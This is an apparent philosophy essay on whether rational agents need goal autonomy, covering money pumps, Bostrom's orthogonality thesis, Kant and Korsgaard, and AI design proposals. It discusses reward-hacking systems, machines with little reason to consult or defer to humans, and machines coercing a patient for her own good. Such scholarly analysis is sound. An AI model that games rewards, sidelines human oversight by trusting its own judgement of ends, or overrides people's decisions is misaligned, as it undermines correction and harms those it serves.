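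Suppose a robot would rather deliver a parcel on time than a day late, and would rather deliver it late than lose it. By continuity, some gamble between punctual delivery and loss is as good to the robot as a late delivery for certain. If that gamble gives a three-quarters chance of being on time, then on a scale from 0 for a lost parcel to 1 for a punctual one, late delivery has a utility of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. The scale is arbitrary, and on one from 1 to 5 late delivery would have a utility of 4.

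Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, one can assign utilities to its options so that the agent always prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These utilities only summarise what the agent prefers. This weakens Bonifacio and colleagues' complaint about an agent that is a slave to an external utility function, because every coherent agent has a utility function in this sense. Calling the function external adds a fact about where the preferences came from.

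None of the axioms refers to such facts. Suppose Ana ranks the three outcomes just as the robot does, but she formed her ranking over ten years of dealing with angry customers, while an engineer loaded the robot's this morning. Both believe that the bridge gives an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 20 per cent chance of losing the parcel in the river, while the ring road guarantees arrival a day late. The bridge has an expected utility of 0.8 and the ring road 0.75, so both should take the bridge. The calculation uses only preferences and beliefs, so two agents that match in both must get the same verdict. Barnard and Simon (2003), in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, likewise describe rationality as what lets an agent connect its actions with its goals, and they allow that an action may serve a goal defined by something other than the agent.

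A goal's origin can still matter indirectly, because an agent may care about it. If Ana found out that the depot had hypnotised her into her ranking, she might want to be rid of it, and her preferences would then differ from the robot's. The instrumental view allows this, and its defenders deny only that every rational agent has to mind where its goals came from.

Still, the absence of origin from the axioms doesn't settle whether origin matters to rationality, since decision theorists left out questions about ends on purpose. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955) presents its own axioms for rational rankings as necessary conditions only. It points out that mountains ordered by height satisfy them too, though mountains aren't rational. A rational agent must therefore meet some further condition, and a Kantian can say that goal autonomy is part of it.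 The argument from the axioms does establish that a demand for goal autonomy can't come from coherence, so anyone who makes the demand needs another basis for it.

Philosophers also dispute the axioms. Many doubt that rationality requires people to compare making two more people literate with helping two more people live to sixty. Larry Temkin argues that someone may reasonably prefer one car to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third, if the most noticeable difference is speed for one pair, safety for another and beauty for the last. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents these disputes, they are about what preferences are and how they must relate to one another, and neither side appeals to where the preferences came from.

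### A robot with three owners

An agent that serves others can still end up incoherent, and some cases seem at first to support claim B. Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tariq jointly own a delivery robot and have to keep it at one of three bases, A, B or C. They tell the robot to follow the majority's preference. They rank the bases as follows.

| Owner | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | A | B | C |
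| Sam | B | C | A |
| Tariq | C | A | B |

Rosa and Tariq prefer A to B, so the robot ranks A above B. Rosa and Sam prefer B to C, so it ranks B above C. By transitivity, it should rank A above C, but Sam and Tariq prefer C to A, so it ranks C above A. The majority's ranking is therefore cyclic, even though each owner's ranking is coherent. Political theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

The circle can cost money. Suppose the robot starts at C and its landlord charges £5 for each move, which is too little to change any owner's order of preference. He offers to move it to B. Rosa and Sam prefer B to C, so the robot pays. He then offers A, which Rosa and Tariq prefer to B, and the robot pays again. Finally he offers C, which Sam and Tariq prefer to A. The robot pays a third time and is back where it began, £15 poorer. All three owners would rather the robot had stayed at C and kept the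 £15, although a majority favoured each move.

Decision theorists call this a money pump, and the landlord can go on working it for as long as the owners' money lasts.

The robot's lack of goal autonomy is not to blame for this, because the owners can remove the circle without giving it any. Suppose they agree that Rosa's ranking decides, and that Sam's and then Tariq's count only where she is indifferent. The robot now ranks A above B and B above C. Starting from C, it pays £5 for B and another £5 for A, then refuses when the landlord offers C. It has spent £10 to get from C to A, which it prefers. The arrangement is unfair to Sam, who likes A least, but the robot's preferences are coherent.

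A points system would work as well. If a base gets two points for each owner who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second, every base gets three, so the robot is indifferent between them and won't pay to move. But it must score all three bases each time, because scoring only the pair on offer would be equivalent to majority voting.

The same circular preferences can arise in an agent that serves nobody. Davidson and colleagues describe a Mr. S., whose head of department offers him three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full professor to associate, and associate to assistant, because the higher rank outweighs a $500 loss of salary. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because a $1,000 difference outweighs rank. The head charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate and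 another $25 to move from associate to full professor. Mr. S. would then rather be an assistant professor again, so the head can move him back for another fee.

Mr. S.'s motives, prestige and money, are both his own. He goes wrong because he has no fixed rate of exchange between them, and any fixed rate would do. If each step in rank is worth $600 to him, the jobs are worth $6,200, $6,100 and $6,000, and he should take the full professorship. If a step is worth $400, they are worth $5,800, $5,900 and $6,000, and he should be an assistant. He and the robot are both incoherent because of an unresolved conflict. The robot's conflict is between three people, but that isn't what makes it a fault.

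A defender of claim B can still point out that Mr. S. can decide for himself what rank is worth, whereas the robot has to wait for its owners. An agent without goal autonomy depends on others to repair this sort of incoherence, and if its owners are careless, it may stay incoherent for a long time. This gives some meaning to "potentially irrational". But it doesn't support claim C, because the owners can fix the incoherence by writing a better rule, and an agent that can settle its own conflicts may fail to do so, as Mr. S. did.

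An agent can also suffer losses in someone else's service without being incoherent. Davidson and colleagues consider the objection that Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, so each might fit a ranking that was coherent when he chose. They reply that preferences are better understood as dispositions that last over a period, but they accept that Mr. S. might not be incoherent if he had changed his mind between trades. The same defence applies to a robot with a single fickle owner. If the owner wants B in the morning, A at noon and C at night, the robot may pay to switch all day even though its preferences are coherent at every moment.

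### Whether intelligence brings better goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and an equally brilliant one might want only that the depot should get whatever the depot wants. If Bostrom is right, the instrumental view doesn't apply only to agents as simple as those considered so far. A much cleverer robot would not necessarily notice that its owners' goals were pointless and stop pursuing them.

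Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a highly intelligent system the goal they intended.

The thesis is close to Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, and Bostrom says it can draw support from Hume. If Hume is right, knowledge alone won't produce a new final goal. But Bostrom doesn't rely on this. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them. Such an agent might even lack anything that works like a human belief or desire.

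Bostrom's thesis is in one respect weaker than the instrumental view. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he leaves open whether rationality requires more. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future in the ordinary way except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, since the man could still be excellent at planning. A Kantian could therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and still insist that the sand-counter is irrational, however intelligent it is. The instrumental view requires the further claim that being rational is only a matter of planning well for coherent goals.

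In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung examines two arguments against the thesis. If sound, each would show that a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, must have, or very probably would have, morally adequate goals.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence, which is superior to humans in all other kinds of reasoning, should be superior in moral reasoning too. Humans can reconsider whether their goals make sense, so it could too, and it would see that making as many paperclips as possible is not worthwhile. Peter Railton adds evidence from psychology, including the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, which suggests that people learn to respond to the moral and nonmoral features of a situation together. If machines are similar, trying to remove their responses to moral features might damage their responses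 to the others.

Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A system might write the best ethics papers and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider its goal, but it would have no motive to change it, since a change would usually lead to fewer paperclips, which is worse by the standard of its present goal. Dung offers two answers to the objection that humans do revise their final goals. The true final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Or intelligence and goals may be independent in AI systems but not in humans.

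The answer about basic drives is weak, because people also come to have final goals that no drive explains, like the courier who forgot her bonus and came to value punctuality for its own sake. But she didn't reason her way to valuing punctuality, so her case doesn't show that intelligence improves goals either. A more serious problem is that Dung's reply assumes that something can motivate the system only if it contributes to a goal the system already has. That is very nearly Hume's conclusion, and a critic who thinks that seeing a good reason can itself move an agent will reject it. Such a critic still has to answer Bostrom's suggestion that a strong enough desire for paperclips would outweigh that reason.

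Railton's argument is also stronger than Dung allows. Dung says that undermining the thesis requires showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities, and that neither argument attempts this. But Railton's hypothesis is about becoming responsive to moral features, and if responding to them includes caring about them, the hypothesis is at least a step towards such a claim. Whether it is true of machines is an empirical question. Even if it is true of them, a clever system without moral goals would be unlikely but not impossible, as Dung notes.

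The other argument Dung examines comes from Olle Häggström. It assumes that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that an intelligent enough agent can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it (internalism). If so, a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and be motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. But the two groups may not overlap much, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

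Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Consider a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and has no inclination to follow it. Strict internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they say that she isn't making a genuine moral judgement when she calls an act wrong. In the same way, a machine might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalism would imply only that the announcement was insincere or lacked its usual meaning. This seems right, and it shows where Häggström's argument fails. If moral judgement requires motivation, we can't assume that a superintelligence would make moral judgements just because it is good at finding things out.

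Dung also appeals to how engineers train AI systems. In standard reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward function that its developers specify, and developers can train systems to do very well on almost any such function. Some systems that were supposed to learn a video game instead learned to collect rewards by moving in circles indefinitely, a pointless activity that they perform with considerable skill. If the reward function fixes a system's final goal, these systems are actual agents that pursue outside goals very competently.

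The reward function may not fix the goal, since a system might come to pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training. Dung relies on a thin notion of a goal, on which a system has a goal if it behaves in a certain pattern. He leaves open whether developers could use just any reward function to train a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If they couldn't, wide competence would limit which goals a system could have. But those limits would apply only to what the goals are, so a system given a suitable goal by its developers would meet them as well as one that had found the same goal for itself.

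### Whether rational action is the pursuit of goals

Bostrom and the critics whom Dung answers all assume that a rational agent has final goals and acts to achieve them. Peli Grietzer rejects this assumption in *After Orthogonality*, a February 2026 essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. Grietzer claims that rational people don't have goals, and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. In Grietzer's view, people act rationally by fitting their actions to practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice in this sense is a network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions, and it tends to sustain and develop itself.

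Grietzer's main example is mathematics, and it draws on the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote that the best mathematics builds on earlier achievements and leads to further good work. If a mathematician's goal were to have as much good mathematics in the world as possible, proving theorems would be a means to that goal, and she should stop whenever something else worked better. Suppose a billionaire promised $100 billion for mathematical research if a leading mathematician did some long division by hand. The long division would promote a great deal of excellent mathematics without being excellent mathematics itself. Grietzer thinks that such cases are unusual, and that mathematicians ordinarily promote mathematics by doing it well. The essay's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". Similarly, a scientist committed to science tries to spread the truth by publishing good research, whereas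 one who wanted only to maximise belief in the truth might use bribery, threats and fraud.

Grietzer also offers a decision rule, which in simplified notation is:

Value(a) = f(x-ness of a) + g(expected x-ness of later actions, given a)

Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. For example, if x is honesty, f might go up to 10 and g up to 3. A blunt truth might score 10 for its own honesty and 1 for its effect on the agent's later honesty, for a total of 11. A slightly less frank answer that builds trust might score 9 and 3, for a total of 12, so the agent would prefer it. A lie that would bring about years of extraordinary honesty scores 0 for its own honesty and at most 3 for its later effects, so the agent will never tell it, however great the later benefit. An agent that simply maximised total honesty would tell the lie if the benefit were large enough.

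Defenders of the instrumental view can reply that the axioms apply to preferences over anything, including how an agent acts, so they don't require all its actions to aim at a separate outcome. Grietzer concedes in the notes to the essay that such choices, like any policy, can be described as maximising expected utility, although their utility function would look unnatural.

The problem with this reply is that if a clever enough description can make any pattern of choices fit the axioms, the axioms can't show that anyone is irrational. Mr. S. could say that being an assistant professor after turning down a full professorship is different from being one straight away. His preferences would then not be circular, and his $50 would have bought him something he wanted. To keep calling him irrational, the instrumental theorist has to say which differences between options are real enough to count.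 That looks like a judgement about what it makes sense to care about, which the instrumental view was supposed to avoid. But it doesn't depend on where goals come from, since a bad excuse would be equally bad from a robot or from a man who had thought of it himself.

Grietzer's own position doesn't help Bonifacio and colleagues much either. Mathematicians learn their standards from teachers and colleagues, and Grietzer hopes developers will train AI systems to value kindness and honesty in the same way. A reader commenting on The Gradient's *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue* objects that if imposing outside criteria on a practice degrades it, as Grietzer warns, then training machines to follow human norms degrades them too. Grietzer needs to answer this objection, but the instrumental theorist doesn't, because they never held that outside criteria do any damage.

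The essay does cause trouble for the distinction between goal autonomy and executive autonomy. The distinction works well for a delivery, but less well if someone asks an agent to be a good friend to her mother. The only result to specify is the friendship itself, and the agent has to keep working out what being a good friend to this particular woman involves. An agent that can do this has some control over the standards of its own success, even though the task came from someone else. A defender of claim C could therefore argue that certain roles require some goal autonomy, but the argument wouldn't extend to couriers.

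## The Kantian view: reason requires ends the agent sets for itself

According to the instrumental view, a rational agent must take the means to its ends. Kantians ask why an agent should follow that rule, and they think a good answer will commit the agent to more than the rule itself. In their view, the rule applies only to agents that can set ends for themselves, so even the simplest kind of rationality depends on a kind of autonomy.

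Kant's idea of autonomy differs from Castelfranchi's and classifies most people and robots differently, so this may support Bonifacio and colleagues less than it seems to.

### Imperatives with and without an "if"

Kant writes in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its idea of a law, an ability he calls the will. A dropped parcel falls without any idea of gravity, whereas a courier may return a lost wallet because she thinks people ought to return lost property. Human beings don't always do what they think is good, so principles of reason apply to them as imperatives, which are expressed with the word "ought". A perfectly good will would need no imperatives, because it would do the right thing anyway.

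Kant distinguishes hypothetical imperatives, which present an action as a means to something else that one wills or might will, from categorical imperatives, which present an action as necessary in itself, whatever else one wants. In his example, "I ought not to lie if I want to keep my reputation" is hypothetical, and it does not apply to a liar who doesn't mind disgrace. "I ought not to lie, even if lying would bring me no disgrace" is categorical.

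Kant agrees with the instrumental theorist about how hypothetical imperatives work. He says the instructions a doctor follows to cure a patient and those a poisoner follows to kill someone are of equal worth insofar as each serves its purpose perfectly, whether or not that purpose is good.

A categorical imperative can't depend on any purpose the agent happens to have, so Kant concludes that it can only restrict the form of the agent's maxim, the principle on which the agent acts. The agent should act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will as a law for everyone. Someone who makes a false promise to get out of trouble fails this test, because if everybody did the same, nobody would believe promises and a false promise wouldn't work.

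### Why one's own inclinations count as outside

Kant defines autonomy as "the property of the will through which it is a law to itself". A will is heteronomous if it looks for its law anywhere else, for example in an object it wants. The agent then reasons "I ought to do this because I want that", and the object in effect determines what the agent should do.

Kant says earlier philosophers saw that duty subjects people to laws but missed that people make those laws themselves. If a law came from elsewhere, something would have to attract or force people to obey it. Their obedience would then rest on an interest, and it makes no difference whether that is "one's own interest or someone else's". He therefore counts as heteronomous any morality based on the pursuit of happiness, moral feeling, an ideal of perfection or the will of God. Bonifacio and colleagues contrast an agent that serves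 an outside utility function with one that serves its own interest, but for Kant both could be heteronomous in the same way.

Kant even describes a person's own inclination as an "alien impulse". A courier's hunger arises in her own body, but how strongly she feels it depends on how nature made her, and her reason plays no part in it. Kant means that the impulse comes from outside the agent's reason, which adds a further sense of "outside" to those of origin, authority and lack of endorsement.

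An agent can therefore be goal-autonomous in Castelfranchi's sense without being autonomous in Kant's. When Ana takes a parcel to Mill Lane so that she can pay her rent, her new goal serves a goal she already had, so she passes Conte and colleagues' 1998 test. But her principle is hypothetical, and if she acts on it only from a wish for comfort, she is heteronomous by Kant's standard.

An agent can also be autonomous in Kant's sense but fail the 1998 test. Suppose Ana is tired and doesn't feel like helping the old man with his box, but carries it anyway because she couldn't will that everybody ignore people in need. Kant thinks one should promote another person's happiness in this way, without relying on any wish of one's own for it. Ana fails the 1998 test, however, unless respect for the moral law counts as one of her existing goals.

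None of this makes paid work irrational. Kant permits any action that is compatible with the autonomy of the will, and delivering parcels for money usually is. Ana would go wrong if she let her wish for money settle the question, so that she would take the job even if she knew the parcel contained stolen medicine. Kantian autonomy requires that she be able to refuse to act on her wishes, but she need not have created them from nothing.

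This gives Kant an answer to the regress about where an agent's first goal comes from. Luck and d'Inverno stopped the regress at motivations such as hunger, which somebody or something else had supplied. Kant stops it at a principle that he thinks an agent accepts simply by being rational. If he is right, Hume was wrong to believe that the standard by which Ana judges her goals is just one more implanted desire.

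### From means to ends

Kant's argument so far concerns morality, and an instrumental theorist could accept it as an account of moral goodness while denying that it has anything to do with rationality. Korsgaard (2008) tries to rule out this response in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, by arguing that the authority of the instrumental rule itself comes from the agent's autonomy. She makes much of the same argument in *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), a lecture at the University of Kansas.

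She begins with a point she finds in Kant, that a principle can be a norm only for those who can violate it, and who can do so by their own lights. Suppose a woman adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar because she thinks it is vodka. Her action is mistaken but not irrational, because it makes sense given what she believes.

If a person's end is simply whatever he is moved to pursue, it seems that nobody could ever break the rule to take the means to his ends. For example, a smoker says that he has given up, and then buys a packet of cigarettes. Either he doesn't really have the end of quitting, so he isn't neglecting the means to it, or he has the end and wrongly believes that buying the packet won't get in the way. In the second case he has a false belief, like the woman with the vinegar, and he hasn't broken the rule in either case.

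The rule would then only describe how people behave. In Korsgaard's example, a friend who tells you that you ought to see a dentist seems to be recommending a visit. If the rule is only a description, though, she is predicting that you would go if you understood what was good for your teeth, just as she might say that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. Being predictable also doesn't make behaviour rational, since reason wouldn't require people to cry and stamp their feet when criticised even if they reliably did so.

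Since the smoker does seem irrational, having an end must involve more than being moved. Korsgaard distinguishes willing an end from wanting it. To will an end is to set oneself to bring it about, which includes making oneself take the means. When the smoker resolves to quit, he makes a commitment. He can violate it because it stays in place even while his craving draws him towards the shop.

According to Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard thinks that choosing an action means committing oneself to a general principle about which features of one's circumstances give one a reason to do it. The smoker, for instance, accepts that the danger to his lungs is a reason to walk past the shop today and on other days like it. If he accepted no such principle, his resolution would be just another impulse, and there would be no reason for it to prevail over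 the craving.

Korsgaard then concludes that reason can't require anyone to take the means to an end unless it also requires some ends. She seems to think that a commitment has authority over a later craving only if there is a reason for the end itself, and that no such reason could exist if reason had no bearing on ends.

This conclusion is the most doubtful part of the argument. Suppose a man takes up chess because he thinks it is a fine game, and decides to try to win a tournament. He now has reason to study openings. He must think that winning is worth the effort, but it doesn't follow that reason requires him, or anyone else, to play chess. Kant's remark about the poisoner also suggests that an agent can be subject to the instrumental rule whatever its end is. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's theory of hypothetical imperatives, treats instrumental reason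 as able to stand alone. Korsgaard could reply that reason may require a few ends, such as respect for other people, and leave chess optional. But she would still need to explain why the chess player's duty to study openings depends on those other ends.

Wallace doubts that an agent must even approve of its ends. He notes that people often show great skill in pursuing things they don't think worthwhile, as many of us do when we procrastinate. Similarly, a teacher might skip a class to go to the beach without believing that the pleasure justifies it. If choosing to go meant accepting that he had good reason to go, this kind of weakness would be hard to explain.

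Korsgaard's explanation is that such a person treats the moment as an exception. Wallace replies with a dilemma. If the teacher thinks the exception is permissible, he isn't acting against his judgement. If he knowingly breaks a principle he accepts, then his choice to go to the beach didn't consist in accepting a principle in its favour.

Wallace still believes that rational agents have a power of choice that goes beyond beliefs and desires. He denies only that using it requires approving of the end chosen. A servant can therefore be instrumentally rational in pursuing an end he doesn't judge good, though he must be able to commit himself to it. For example, a soldier may think a hill isn't worth taking but still decide to obey the order to take it. He is then instrumentally rational if he plans the attack well and irrational if he leaves his ammunition behind.

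### When somebody puts an end into an agent

In a passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* that Korsgaard quotes, Kant says that others can force him to do things that are means to an end, but can never force him to have an end. "Only I can make something my end," he writes. A captor can make a prisoner dig a tunnel, for example, but the prisoner digs to avoid a beating, and the tunnel remains the captor's end.

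If Kant is right, nobody can put an end into a rational agent. They can put in at most an impulse, which the agent can still accept or reject. Korsgaard mentions people who act on a post-hypnotic suggestion. When asked why they did something odd, they make up a plausible reason and believe it. Korsgaard uses the case to show how keen people are to hide their failures of self-control from themselves. It also shows that an agent can give fluent reasons for pursuing a goal without having set that goal.

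The delivery robot is different, because it can't accept or reject the address that the depot types in. Korsgaard draws a comparison with logic. Someone's beliefs that it is raining and that rain makes the bridge slippery might cause him to believe that the bridge is slippery, but he hasn't inferred it unless he puts the two beliefs together himself. She says the difference is like that between jumping off a cliff and falling off. In the robot, a stored address and a stored map cause the wheels to turn towards the bridge. If this is all that happens, the robot isn't following the rule to take the means to its ends, nor is it breaking the rule when a loose wire stops it in the road.

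On the Kantian view, an agent whose ends are merely put into it seems to be arational, which differs from the verdict Bonifacio and colleagues reached. Kantians can accept their claim A, that such an agent has no autonomy, and a version of claim C, that an agent must be autonomous to be rational. But they would not be satisfied with an agent that revised its preferences to suit its past investments, since that might only replace one inclination with another. They also have to reject claim B for the robot. In Kantian terms, "potentially irrational" describes an autonomous agent, because an agent must be able to govern itself by reason before it can fail to do so.

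A soldier under orders can judge whether he ought to obey. If he treats every order as settling the matter, he has adopted a principle of obedience, and Kantians can criticise him for that principle. Their criticism depends on whether an agent can judge its ends, not on what it is made of. Only the soldier, not the robot, has this ability, so Kantians can't follow Bonifacio and colleagues in applying a single charge of irrationality to both.

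Korsgaard's lecture also undermines the premise that serving another's interest against one's own is irrational. Many economists treat the rule of self-interest as if it were the instrumental rule. Korsgaard points out that the instrumental rule doesn't specify which ends to have, whereas the rule of self-interest requires an agent to prefer its own greatest satisfaction to anything else it wants. Defending the premise therefore requires a theory of what is good for an agent, which instrumental rationality alone can't provide.

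The verdict on simple robots leaves open what to think about more complicated machines. If a robot checked its plans for mistakes, compared its goals and dropped some of them, it might be determining itself, or one part of it might just be causing changes in another. Korsgaard calls the nature of self-determination one of the deepest problems of philosophy. She thinks that Kant's principles describe what it consists in, but she doesn't argue for this in the lecture. Without an independent test of self-determination, a Kantian can say that an agent without a will is arational, but may not be able to say which agents lack one.

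### Whether a missed means is already a fault

Korsgaard's claim that nobody could break the instrumental rule depends on equating a person's end with whatever moves him at the time. Humeans can reject this, because desires can last for years. A smoker may show his desire to quit by throwing out his lighters or feeling disgusted with himself on Sunday evening, then buy a packet on Monday, knowing that this will defeat the desire. Anyone who watches him long enough can detect the fault without supposing that he has a will in Korsgaard's sense.

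A Kantian will reply that the observer has found a conflict but hasn't yet shown a fault. The smoker has one lasting disposition to avoid cigarettes and another to buy them. His behaviour alone doesn't settle whether buying cigarettes is a lapse from his wish to quit or the wish to quit is interfering with his smoking. To say that he fails on Monday, one has to assume that his resolution has some authority over him, and Korsgaard's theory is meant to explain that authority.

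The reply only partly succeeds, because a Humean can treat the conflict as a failure of coherence. The smoker can restore coherence either by no longer buying cigarettes or by giving up his resolution, so the resolution needs no special authority. But the Kantian can still ask why the smoker should care about coherence, and the answer "because incoherent people get less of what they want" itself relies on the instrumental rule.

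Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason*, raises the possibility that there is no instrumental norm to explain. On the Humean picture he describes, what a person ought to do depends on how his desires relate to the world, and he can at most use reason to discover it. If that is right, the smoker may have good reason to avoid the shop, but he is under no separate rational requirement to take the means to his ends. Korsgaard then can't infer anything about his will from the authority of such a requirement. But it also becomes harder to explain what is wrong with the smoker himself, since he knows everything he needs to and still buys the cigarettes.

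Whether the delivery robot is arational depends largely on this dispute. Suppose it has a lasting disposition to deliver parcels, represents the bridge as the only way to Mill Lane, and stays in the garage. If conflict between goals, beliefs and actions is enough for irrationality, the robot is irrational, even though the depot supplied its goal. If irrationality also requires a commitment the agent has made, the robot has only broken down.

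### How anyone can freely do wrong

Kant concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same". This raises a problem about wrongdoing. A man who steals a parcel because he wants money acts on an inclination, so on Kant's account his will is heteronomous. If a heteronomous will isn't free, he didn't steal freely, and it seems unfair to blame him.

The problem is especially awkward for Korsgaard, who insists that agents must be able to violate a norm. If the smoker stops determining himself as soon as his craving overcomes him, buying cigarettes is something that happens to him. He hasn't violated the instrumental rule any more than if someone had pushed him into the shop. Her theory would rule out irrationality just as completely as the view she criticises.

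Kantians answer that someone can be under a law without obeying it. Kant says that imperatives apply to a will that doesn't necessarily do what they command, and freedom, on this reading, is the power to act on principles of reason. The thief has this power and doesn't use it. He let his wish for money determine what he did, so the wish alone didn't push his hand towards the parcel. His heteronomy is therefore partly his own doing, and he can be to blame for it.

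This answer uses "autonomy" to mean both the power to govern oneself by reason, which the thief has, and the exercise of that power, which is missing when he steals. Kant supports the claim about the power by considering what reasoning is like from the inside. A person can't regard a judgement as the work of her own reason while thinking that something else dictates it. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* draws a related distinction, contending that two of Korsgaard's arguments establish autonomy of different strengths.

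The distinction weakens the link between rationality and goal autonomy. If only the power is necessary for being subject to rational standards, an agent could take all its goals from other people and still be rational or irrational in pursuing them, as long as it could reject them. Even the power has to come in degrees to fit ordinary cases. Korsgaard says that addiction may make it impossible, "or maybe just hard", for an addict to follow the reasons he recognises. His conduct is irrational if following them is just hard, but if it is impossible, he seems more like the robot with the loose wire.

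### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard is a constitutivist. As David Enoch explains in *Shmagency revisited* (2011), constitutivists hope to derive what people ought to do from the standards or aims that make something an action or an agent. Enoch made the best-known objection to this project in an earlier paper, *Agency, shmagency* (2006).

Chess illustrates the objection. A woman who moves her rook diagonally isn't playing chess, but she may be happy playing a similar game, "shmess". Likewise, Korsgaard may tell the smoker that he doesn't fully count as an agent unless he commits himself to his ends. He could answer that he is content to be a "shmagent", who does things very like actions without the commitment. Enoch argues that to criticise him, constitutivists need a reason for being an agent instead of a shmagent. They can't get this reason from the rules of agency, because the question is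 whether to follow those rules.

Constitutivists usually reply that agency, unlike chess, isn't optional. A person can stop playing chess, but deciding not to act is itself a choice. And anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, as agents do. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* instead denies that constitutivists need to supply a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could still give agents authoritative reasons to act, much as a father has duties to his children even if he had no particular reason to become a father.

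These replies help more against a shmagent who claims to stand outside agency than against someone who admits to being an agent but doesn't mind being a poor one. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess all day can't leave the game, but he may see no reason to play well. To persuade the indifferent agent, Korsgaard would have to show that agency matters to him, not only that he can't escape it.

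The claim that nobody can avoid being an agent also gives no guidance to an engineer, who can choose whether to build an agent or a shmagent. A delivery robot with no will may already resemble a shmagent, and the Kantian argument doesn't imply that having a will would make it a better courier.

### Machines that assess their ends

Ava Thomas Wright and Jacob Sparks, of California Polytechnic State University, think engineers do have reason to build machines that reason about ends. Their paper *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023) responds to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. They welcome this as a step away from machines that pursue a fixed objective set by an engineer. But people may want things that aren't good, and Wright and Sparks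 want machines to be able to judge for themselves whether those things are good. They say a machine that used sophisticated means to pursue pointless ends would not really be intelligent, even if people wanted those ends.

Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, because he uses the word "intelligent" differently, to mean only skilled at prediction and planning. The more important disagreement is about what rationality covers. Wright and Sparks want machines to respond to reasons for adopting ends, but they say the machines need not be autonomous in Kant's sense and may never be capable of the freedom that such autonomy requires. If they are right, an agent could be rational about its ends without having set them for itself. Korsgaard would presumably ask whether such a machine really responded to reasons, or whether features of its situation merely caused it to behave as if it did.

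Wright and Sparks also think their approach explains better than Russell's why a machine should be uncertain. On Russell's model, a machine that doesn't know what people want has an incentive to consult them, and even to let them switch it off. Wright and Sparks call the role of uncertainty in his account ad hoc, and propose that a machine that reflects on reasons would be uncertain in the right way. Their proposal may weaken that incentive. People usually know more than a machine about what they want, but they have no similar advantage in knowing what is worth wanting, so a machine that trusted its own judgement about good ends might have little reason to consult them.

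In a companion piece, *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) argues that a machine of Russell's kind should interpret human behaviour as an attempt to act autonomously in Kant's sense, rather than to satisfy preferences. Wright says that machines themselves can't choose which of their incentives to treat as a reason. Engineers can program them to do what is right, but not to choose it freely because it is right.

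Wright describes a patient who is afraid of pain and so refuses a treatment she needs. Wright argues that, on the economic model, the patient must be making a mistake and would change her mind if she knew more. A machine that reasoned this way might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment and force or trick her into having it. If she strongly objected to tricks, it might coax her like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian would say that she knows she should have the treatment and is giving in to fear. A machine that took this view would first respect her decision and then help her overcome her fear.

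Wright says that, on the economic model, we can't call the patient irrational without abandoning the instrumental rule. The argument relies on Korsgaard's claim that nobody could break that rule if ends were only desires. A Humean who treats desires as lasting dispositions will reject that claim. The patient wants to be well, knows that the treatment is the only way, and refuses it, so her attitudes conflict whether or not she has a Kantian will. Wright's worry about coercion remains, though, because a machine could recognise that the patient was irrational and still override her if it gave her decision no weight apart from its effect on her health.

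## The endorsement view: autonomy depends on how an agent relates to its goals

A strict test of origin would leave nobody autonomous, because genes, upbringing and culture shape everyone's goals. If the nurse who took her vocation from her mother had rebelled instead, something would have caused that too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out, everything people do is a response to circumstances outside their control, yet only some influences seem to stop them governing themselves. The usual examples are brainwashing and addiction.

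Incompatibilists hold that no one governs themselves if earlier causes fully determine what people do. On this view, a brainwashed man differs from the nurse only in that his lack of control is easier to see. Endorsement theorists think there is a bigger difference, which lies in the nurse's present attitude to her vocation.

### Desires about desires

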